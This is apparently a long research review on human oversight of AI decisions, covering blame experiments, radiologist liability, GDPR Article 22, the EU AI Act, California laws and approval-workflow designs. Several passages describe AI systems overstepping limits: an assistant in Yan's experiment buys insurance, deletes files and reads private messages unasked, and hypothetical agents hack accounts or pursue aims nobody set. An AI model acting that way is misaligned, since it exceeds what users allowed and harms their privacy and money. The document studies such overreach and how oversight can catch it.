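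Ratings of how far each party caused the loss followed the same pattern. When one party gave an innocent instruction and the other turned it into a crime, participants blamed the second party more, whether it was a person or an AI. When both went along with the crime, they blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. They also judged the AI less harshly for the same choice, giving it 74 points for deciding to hack and the person 94.

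None of these stories includes an approval. A user who reads "transfer money from these accounts" and clicks "allow" knows how the AI will get the money, so people would probably treat that user like the one who ordered the hacking. They might treat a user who approved a harmless-looking command that hid the theft more like the one who only asked for money. These are guesses, but one more version of the story could test them.

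A later experiment in the series split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. If Zimmerman is right that one party's blame doesn't shrink because others are also to blame, they were making a mistake, which a company could exploit by describing its product as a collection of separate agents. The two figures come from samples recruited for different experiments, though, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

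Unlike these stories, where everybody knows who decided to commit the crime, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) covers mistakes where nobody can tell who made the decision. In four experiments with 1,801 participants, an employee processed bank loans with either an AI or a human colleague, and the team did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI.

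This happened even when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually like to shift blame away from themselves. In the first experiment they gave themselves 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and that this statistically explained the difference. They didn't preregister the experiments, and people who have actually made a mistake at a bank may react differently from those who only imagine it.

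The drone supervisors felt less responsible when working with an AI, while the imaginary loan officers felt more responsible. The two results are compatible if people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. The loan officers seemed freer than their AI teammate, and the supervisors with one button didn't seem free at all. People can also rely on an AI without thinking it is responsible. In *Capable but Amoral?*, an older experiment by Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), participants accepted an AI's recommendations more often than a human expert's but held the AI less responsible.

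### Doctors in front of mock jurors

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist as a jury would. One group read about a patient suing over a missed brain bleed, and the other about a patient suing over a missed abnormality in the chest. The groups had 652 and 682 people, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Each person read one of five versions of the case, four of which included an AI.

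In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it but the radiologist had not. Telling participants how often the AI's all-clears are wrong helped the radiologist, reducing the share siding with the patient from half to a third where both had missed the bleed.

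Some of the extra blame for overruling the AI may be fair, because a radiologist who gets a warning has a reason to look again. That reason is weaker if the AI often gives false alarms. If 19 out of 20 flagged scans are normal, a careful radiologist will overrule most of the flags and will occasionally be wrong. A juror who sees only the one case where the AI was right will struggle to judge how much of the blame is fair without knowing the error rates.

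The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read that an AI had correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist had found no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Participants may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The researchers didn't test why the results differed.

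Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, who worries that radiologists now have too much to lose by disagreeing with an AI. If they give in to every flag, patients go through unnecessary tests and anxiety.

This pressure applies more to alarms than to all-clears. Radiologists who agreed with an AI that had also missed the bleed were blamed only slightly less often than those without AI (50% against 56%), and with about 130 people per version, that gap could easily be chance. A draft that doesn't mention urgency works like an all-clear, so pointing out that the AI also missed the symptom might not help the hospital's doctor much.

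An AI can also support a treatment that departs from normal practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Everyone read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

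| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejected standard advice therefore got neither increase. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor could get only one of the two increases. Because they were similar in size, accepting and rejecting the advice looked about equally reasonable.

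German doctors were more lenient overall, but they also rated accepting standard advice (6.03) above rejecting it (5.31). German laypeople rated a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose almost the same whether or not the AI had recommended it. All these averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so people found even the lowest-rated decision fairly reasonable. The answers concern a single story and date from 2023 and 2024, so opinions of medical AI may have changed since.

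### Tool or partner?

Some companies now call their AI agents "teammates" or "employees". Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026) and found that 23% worked for organisations that list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. They then gave managers the same five documents, with planted errors, to review and sign off. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had. According to the magazine Success, 813 responses were reliable enough to count.

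Labelling the AI an "employee" instead of a "tool" had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes across the whole sample. An effect appeared only among managers whose companies already put AI on their organisation charts. When the drafts came from an "AI employee", these managers caught 7 percentage points fewer errors, a fall of about 16%, and were 22 points more likely to ask for another review. They also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

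This fits an anecdote in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. When something goes wrong at a company that named its AI agent Kevin, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

But if 23% of the 813 managers belonged to this subgroup, only about 60 of them were assigned to each label. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the characteristics that the researchers balanced across the three labels, and having AI on the chart isn't one of them. Organisations that put AI on their charts also tend to be larger and to have managers who are keener on AI, so something other than the chart may explain why these managers responded to the label. The paper is a preliminary draft, and most of its authors work for the research institute of the consultancy BCG.

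The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that managers reviewed the drafts most carefully when they thought a person had written them. This makes it less likely that thinking of the author as a colleague is enough on its own to make people relax, because that group should then have been among the least careful.

The evidence that calling an AI a partner reduces people's effort comes from only one subgroup in one unfinished study. There is even less evidence about whether the label changes whom outsiders blame. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human teammate, so their results can't show whether participants would have blamed the loan officer differently if the bank had called the same AI a tool.

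## What does the law count as a meaningful approval?

The main legal rules on automated decisions depend largely on how much a person contributed to the decision, not on whether a company calls its AI a tool or an employee. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 doesn't apply when a doctor properly reviews an AI's proposal, but it may still apply when the doctor only clicks to approve it.

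### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 works as a ban on solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

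Employers could easily avoid this ban if any click counted as human involvement. In 2017, EU data protection regulators said in draft guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", according to a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned adds. If someone routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing it, the regulators still treat the decision as solely automated.

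According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a person has the authority to review the result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that authority. The person can do so without changing the result, just as a judge who reads ten appeals and rejects them all has still reviewed them.

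The doctor with six seconds per draft has authority over it but not enough time to assess it. Article 22 may not cover the harmful reply, though, because a message normally isn't a decision with serious effects. A draft that treats an urgent symptom as routine might count as one, since the regulators give access to health services as an example. But the hospital could answer that the system only left something out and never made a decision about urgency.

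The physiotherapy plan is a better fit, because it determines how much treatment the patient gets. If doctors approve such plans without assessing them, the hospital needs the patients' explicit consent or a suitable law, since the plans use health data.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 may still apply to the earlier, automated part of a process even if a real decision-maker comes at the end. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It maintained that its business partners made the decisions.

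The Court set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a "determining role".

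The Court was worried that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would create a loophole. SCHUFA would then not owe the customer an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The second step is the important one for approvers. The Court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score and didn't examine how carefully bank employees considered it. So an organisation can't assume that having a person at the end of the process is enough. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, said it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. A lender that treated the same score as a minor factor might get a different result.

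If the hospital's doctors accept the proposed number of sessions in almost every case, a court might likewise treat the proposal as the decision. But the judgment concerned a separate agency and lender, and the loophole is smaller if the hospital runs the system itself and can find out how it works. Doctors may also accept almost every plan because the plans are good, and the judgment includes no method for distinguishing justified agreement from deference.

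The rule may change. AK Europa (2026), an interest group, objected that the European Commission's proposed GDPR reform would move away from the general ban. A Council draft then appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the campaign group EDRi. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 applies until a reform passes.

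### Showing that a review was real

The GDPR requires the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The hospital therefore has to show what its doctors did, and a record of 970 approvals under a doctor's name shows only that the doctor clicked 970 times.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes more useful evidence. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its checklist is a self-assessment for those institutions and not a formal test of compliance, though the law firm behind DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) considers it useful well beyond them. It includes these checks:

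- The organisation records every override and measures how many errors reviewers detect.
- Auditors sample the decision logs, for example 10% of them, including both positive and negative outcomes.
- The organisation plants anomalies where this won't harm anyone, and measures how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.
- Reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, and the organisation periodically tests their decisions without the system's help.
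- Reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without risking reprisals.

The number of overrides has the same weakness as the approval rate, while planting errors measures how often reviewers catch them. A workload limit shows only that reviewers had enough time, but the lack of a limit can be strong evidence against the hospital if the doctor had 200 drafts to review in 20 minutes.

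The EDPS also recommends finding the root cause of a failure rather than a scapegoat. In the hospital, this would mean checking the screen and the schedule before disciplining the doctor.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR restricts some decisions made without human involvement. The EU AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring. It requires human oversight of these systems even if a person makes the final decision.

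Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
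- stop the system safely.

Much of Article 14's list of abilities corresponds to the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could give overseers every ability on the list and still sell a system whose errors they usually miss, although the word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to object.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, and that could remove the safeguard where a false match does the most harm.

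Requiring both people to verify the match separately is important. If each misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% get past both. The second person may add almost nothing if both find the same faces difficult, or if the second simply trusts the first.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. "Support" presumably includes enough time, so six seconds per draft would be hard to defend. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role. The deployer can't explain that role accurately without knowing what the reviewer contributed.

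These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers split the AI Act changes from the rest of the reform to extend that deadline in time (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The EU adopted the AI changes on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

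The hospital's drafting system may not be high-risk. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and some medical software can qualify as a regulated product, but classification depends heavily on what the provider intends the system to do. If the provider sells it only to help doctors with correspondence, the oversight rules may not apply, even though its drafts influence whether patients learn that a symptom is urgent.

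AI agents create another difficulty because, as Baum and colleagues point out, the usual models of oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can intervene. An agent may take dozens of small steps an hour that are harmless individually but damaging together, and approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They argue that limits set in advance could count as oversight under Article 14. That seems reasonable if someone later inspects what the agent did and revises the limits, but limits that nobody revisits after setup would be a weak safeguard.

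### Should the law name automation bias?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, even though the workplace also contributes to it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many drafts a doctor has to read. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

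Awareness may not help much. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in using AI critically, and still did worse when the researchers planted errors in the AI's recommendations. The trial can't show how much worse they would have done without the training, but it gives little reason to think a warning would be enough.

Enforcement is also difficult. A doctor who sends a faulty draft may have deferred to the AI, or may not have known enough to recognise the symptom even without it. To show automation bias, a regulator would need evidence of what the doctor would have done without the draft, which is easier to get for a group of doctors than for one. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for the bias.

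Naming automation bias in a law still has a practical benefit, because a hospital can then hardly claim that over-reliance was unforeseeable. But the hospital could try the same argument on the doctor by saying it had warned them about the bias. This would be unfair if the hospital kept the six-second pace, because the warning would not give the doctor time to check.

### The UK and California

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that, under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it, so rubber-stamping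 doesn't count.

The UK has also made it easier for organisations to make solely automated decisions. For most data, an organisation whose reviewers fail the test can still automate the decision if it informs people, lets them contest the result and provides human intervention on request. Decisions that use health data remain under tighter restrictions, so the hospital would gain more than an ordinary retailer from describing a token review as meaningful.

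California's privacy regulations set three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to change the decision. The second requirement is more specific than the EU and UK wording, and a doctor who sees only the proposed plan, and never the patient's record, would probably fail it. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including those on employment and healthcare, have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations may not apply to the hospital, though, because California's privacy law exempts much medical information and applies mainly to larger for-profit businesses.

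Another California law, AB 3030, fits the draft replies almost exactly. Since 2025, health facilities and practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. If the hospital were in California, any reply a doctor approved without reading would need the notice.

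California's SB 1120, a 2024 law covering health insurers, allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to decide that treatment isn't medically necessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own clinical circumstances. A process like the one ProPublica described at Cigna is harder to reconcile with this law than with a rule that requires only a doctor's signature.

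In September 2026 California added a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The strength of such a ban depends on how it defines human involvement. Even the three-part test in the privacy regulations might count a review like Linda Buck's as human involvement. She read the personnel file and had the authority to decide, but a biased report led to the dismissal.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Evidence that would help to show a real review |
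|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The controller | What reviewers could see, and how often they catch known errors |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider for design, the deployer for staffing and monitoring | Instructions, training records and system logs |
| UK Act of 2025 | The controller | Signs that reviewers understood the output and could overrule it |
| California privacy regulations | The business | A record of the other information reviewers considered |
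| California's AB 3030 | The health facility or practice | A record that a licensed professional opened and read the message |

None of these rules places its main duty on an employed reviewer. A doctor who runs her own practice may be the controller or deployer, but a doctor employed by a hospital normally isn't. The fines are also aimed at organisations. They can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the AI Act's oversight duties. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two figures.

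The doctor can still face a negligence claim or professional discipline. The hospital's breach may help the doctor's defence, because a missing workload limit suggests that a careful review wasn't possible. But the patient's lawyers will start with the reply and the doctor's name under it, and the doctor may not have access to the hospital's records.

### Sorting liability by the kind of interaction

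Rules on automated decisions don't settle who has to compensate the patient. Under another California law, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously, according to *Acting with AI*. The law leaves open how to divide responsibility among the remaining parties.

The proposal in *Acting with AI* is to classify the particular step that caused the harm and then apply a familiar rule from US law:

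| What happened | Comparable human case | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A person used the AI as a tool and controlled each step. | Someone uses a product. | The maker, if the product was defective or lacked a warning |
| A person set the goal, and the agent chose the means. | A client hires an independent contractor. | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
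| The AI gave advice, and a person acted on it. | A professional relies on a specialist. | The person, the developer or both, depending on what the person could check |
| The agent pursued an aim nobody gave it. | An employee abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a "frolic". | The developer, for a defective design |

A court would use the interaction log, a timed record of instructions, outputs and actions, to classify the step. It would check whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, and whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent had taken a high-risk action, such as committing money, without confirmation. A user who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode could bear more of the fault, but only if the choice was informed and specific.

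The doctor's approval belongs in the third row, where the professional has a duty to "cross-examine" the advice by using independent judgement, noticing obvious errors and seeking clarification where the advice is unclear. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. They could have looked the cases up, but they went on defending the brief even after others questioned whether the cases existed.

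This duty depends on the information available. If a system presents a guess as an established fact and hides its sources, the developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the output shows its uncertainty and includes an instruction to check it, a professional who doesn't check bears more of the fault. This division of responsibility is sensible for false statements, but the statements in the harmful reply were accurate, and negligent misrepresentation normally requires false information. The patient would have to argue that the omission made the whole reply misleading, or rely on ordinary negligence or a product defect.

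The comparisons with contractors and employees also have a gap. The injured person can usually sue a contractor but not an AI agent, so the proposal moves liability to the developer or deployer. There is good reason to do this because they can help prevent the harm by building in spending limits and confirmations, but that reason doesn't come from the old rule about contractors.

A log can show that the doctor opened the draft for six seconds and never opened the patient's message, but not whether the doctor understood the symptom. The company or hospital that controls the log may also prefer not to record damaging details, so the proposal would let courts count missing or selective records against whoever controlled them. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against actual judgments, and that users may start clicking through confirmations out of habit.

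### Does requiring review make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues against relying on them. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence suggests people usually can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto the people operating those systems.

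This can happen even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose a hospital would refuse to use a drafting system without review if more than 1% of its drafts were faulty. Because doctors will check the drafts, it accepts a system with a 3% fault rate. If the doctors catch a third of the faults, 2% of replies are still faulty, twice the rate the hospital would have accepted without review. At that catch rate, patients are better off than with an unreviewed 1% system only if the reviewed system's fault rate is below 1.5%.

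Green wants to replace this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who also bear much of the responsibility for the drafts in the hospital case.

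The EDPS accepts part of the criticism. In its checklist, it warns that oversight is not a "silver bullet" or a substitute for sound design, and that an organisation shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. A legal test that examined only the reviewer would miss flaws in the system itself, because even a careful doctor can't make an unsuitable system suitable for triage.

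The case for keeping human review is that testing a system in advance can't reveal everything it will get wrong. For example, a committee that approves a drafting system in March can't know that a particular patient will describe an urgent symptom in June. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard against risks that remain after technical precautions. The clinicians who rejected around three-quarters of the wrong heart-rhythm readings show that human review can work when people have something to check against.

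Human review also lets the affected person present facts the system never had. A loan applicant may be able to explain that a debt on her file belongs to somebody else. An official with the authority to correct the record can use that explanation, while a better credit-scoring model may repeat the error. This is a reason to keep the GDPR's right to human intervention even where automated decisions are more accurate on average.

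Green's argument is strongest against treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe. It gives less reason to remove a reviewer who catches errors, provided the organisation would have accepted the system without relying on the reviewer to catch them or has measured how many the reviewer catches. None of the rules in the table above clearly requires that measurement for every approval, so a hospital with trained doctors, complete logs and an override button might still not know how many faulty drafts its doctors let through.

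## Which changes to the workflow make approval meaningful?

Some changes to a workflow help the approver notice faults, while others give the approver more power to act on them. In the physiotherapy example, the doctor already knows that 10 sessions is too many and only needs a way to enter 5. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this kind of control in an Amazon product for building agents. The product can ask a person to confirm an action, or hand the action back so the person can change the details before it runs.

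The harmful reply is a harder case, because the doctor didn't notice that anything was missing. A good remedy would help doctors catch more harmful drafts without making them reject many more sound ones or spend hours longer reviewing.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

A doctor who reads the AI's draft first may interpret the patient's message in light of it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that approvers record their own view before the AI's recommendation appears. This also documents what the approver thought at the time.

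*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, reviews research on "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people before they can accept an answer automatically. In tasks with a single decision, holding back the AI's advice or making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three of these methods failed to reduce bias when 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among those who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

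Doctors could read the patient's message and choose "today", "this week" or "no visit needed" before the draft appears. This would be quicker than writing a full reply first, which would cancel out the time the system saves. If each choice takes 20 seconds, 200 messages a day would take about 67 minutes. The software could then flag any draft that doesn't match the doctor's choice.

This would target the error that harmed the patient. The doctor would also judge urgency independently of the draft, which is close to what the Supreme Court asked of employers in *Staub*. It wouldn't help a doctor who misjudges the symptom or catch a misspelled medicine. Doctors might accept the extra work because it also protects them. Mock jurors were less likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

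### Prompts that force reflection

An approval screen can also interrupt the doctor after the draft appears. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions for high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). The paper describes earlier research in which people overrelied on an AI less often when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

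A doctor who sees the same question on the 150th draft of the day can probably answer it without thinking. A one-session experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts through months of such repetition.

Reviewers may catch more errors if they are asked more specific questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In the hospital, the doctor could be asked "Does the patient mention a symptom that the draft doesn't address?" instead of "Have you reviewed this draft?" to make it clear what to look for.

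The screen could also make the answer easier to find. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Highlighting the patient's sentence about the symptom would make checking easy, but only if the software recognises the symptom as important.

Making checking easier doesn't always make it more accurate, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Saving time is useful, but the extra confidence could lead people to stop checking too soon.

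### Planted errors with feedback

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital could add faulty AI-drafted replies to a doctor's queue in the same way. If the doctor approved one, the screen would show the symptom that the draft failed to address. Doctors rarely find out which of the real drafts they approved were faulty.

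Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They did not test whether this raises the catch rate, but Wolfe's visual search experiment gives some reason to expect that more frequent faults would keep doctors alert. If 2 of a doctor's 200 daily drafts are faulty, adding 8 planted ones would raise the faulty share from 1% to about 5%.

The extra reading adds only 4% to the work. The software would also have to stop a planted draft from reaching a patient if the doctor approves it.

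The more serious harm is to the doctors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the results to evaluate performance. A hospital that allowed six seconds per draft and disciplined doctors for missing planted errors would be using the tests to create a moral crumple zone. The results are more useful for judging the workflow. If most doctors miss the same planted error, the hospital should first check for problems with the screen or the schedule.

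### Fewer approvals

Approvers could give each request more attention if they received fewer of them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reserving step-by-step confirmation for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. Agents should otherwise prefer steps that people can undo, such as saving a draft or doing a trial run.

Suppose 40 of the hospital's 200 daily messages mention a symptom, and the system answers the others without a doctor. A doctor who had six seconds to review each draft would now have 30 seconds for each of the 40, in the same total time.

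This works only if the system picks the right 40. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. The second system was probably better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. The hospital would have to sort by the patient's message, because a draft that leaves out urgent advice looks like a routine reply.

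### The experiment with user-written rules

Users could also reduce the number of requests by writing rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the US who didn't work in the software industry. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to do things nobody had asked for, such as buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

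One group had to approve or deny every action. In another, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting 8 run and sending 10 to the participant. The last group set four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The options for each rule were "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". The few actions outside these categories ran automatically, and none of them was overreach.

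| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

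Users explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me first". Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "do it automatically" rules let 15 through, and the remaining 199 went to the users as approval requests.

Yan argues that writing a rule requires both a preference and a commitment. Someone who chooses "ask me first" expresses a preference for deciding case by case but doesn't commit to any decision. "Ask" blocks nothing by itself, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". Before the simulated day, participants had also said what they would want in similar situations. They later approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had answered "never" to.

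Choosing "ask" was often sensible, since a rule against all spending would have blocked the ride to the airport. That reason doesn't apply to private information, because every action in that category was overreach. Yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" there, while 23 chose "ask". As Yan points out, they had to write the rule without knowing what the assistant would try to do.

The distinction between preference and commitment explains why so many decisions came back to the users, but not why they then approved more overreach than people who were asked about everything. The 60.4% figure already counts the actions that "never" rules blocked, so the overall difference can't be explained by the wariest people choosing "never" and leaving more trusting people to answer the requests. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the dangerous actions. The experiment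 didn't test this, and Yan doesn't claim to know the cause.

Some of the approvals weren't really mistakes. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about an unrequested call to confirm a flight approved it, as did 30 of the 34 people who had to review every action. A helpful call does little harm, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Approvals to read private messages are harder to excuse. Among those who were asked, 17 of 23 rule-writers let the assistant read them, compared with 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action.

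The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

Cutting the number of requests may not be enough to make approval meaningful. Participants in the group with the model received 10 requests instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, yet they blocked no more overreach. The model had sent them the harder cases, which may explain the extra time. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so approvers' sense of control is a poor measure of their actual control.

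Yan suggests that, before people choose a rule, the software should show them examples of the actions they would be asked to approve and estimate how often they would be asked. The software could also propose narrower rules based on past decisions, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Both ideas might encourage people to choose a rule other than "ask".

### Approving plans

An approver can judge an agent's plan before the work starts instead of judging each step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers doing this by drafting plans with their agents to make sure the agents understand what the task requires. Claude Code users accept nearly every command but reject 39% of plans, although many of those rejections may be matters of taste.

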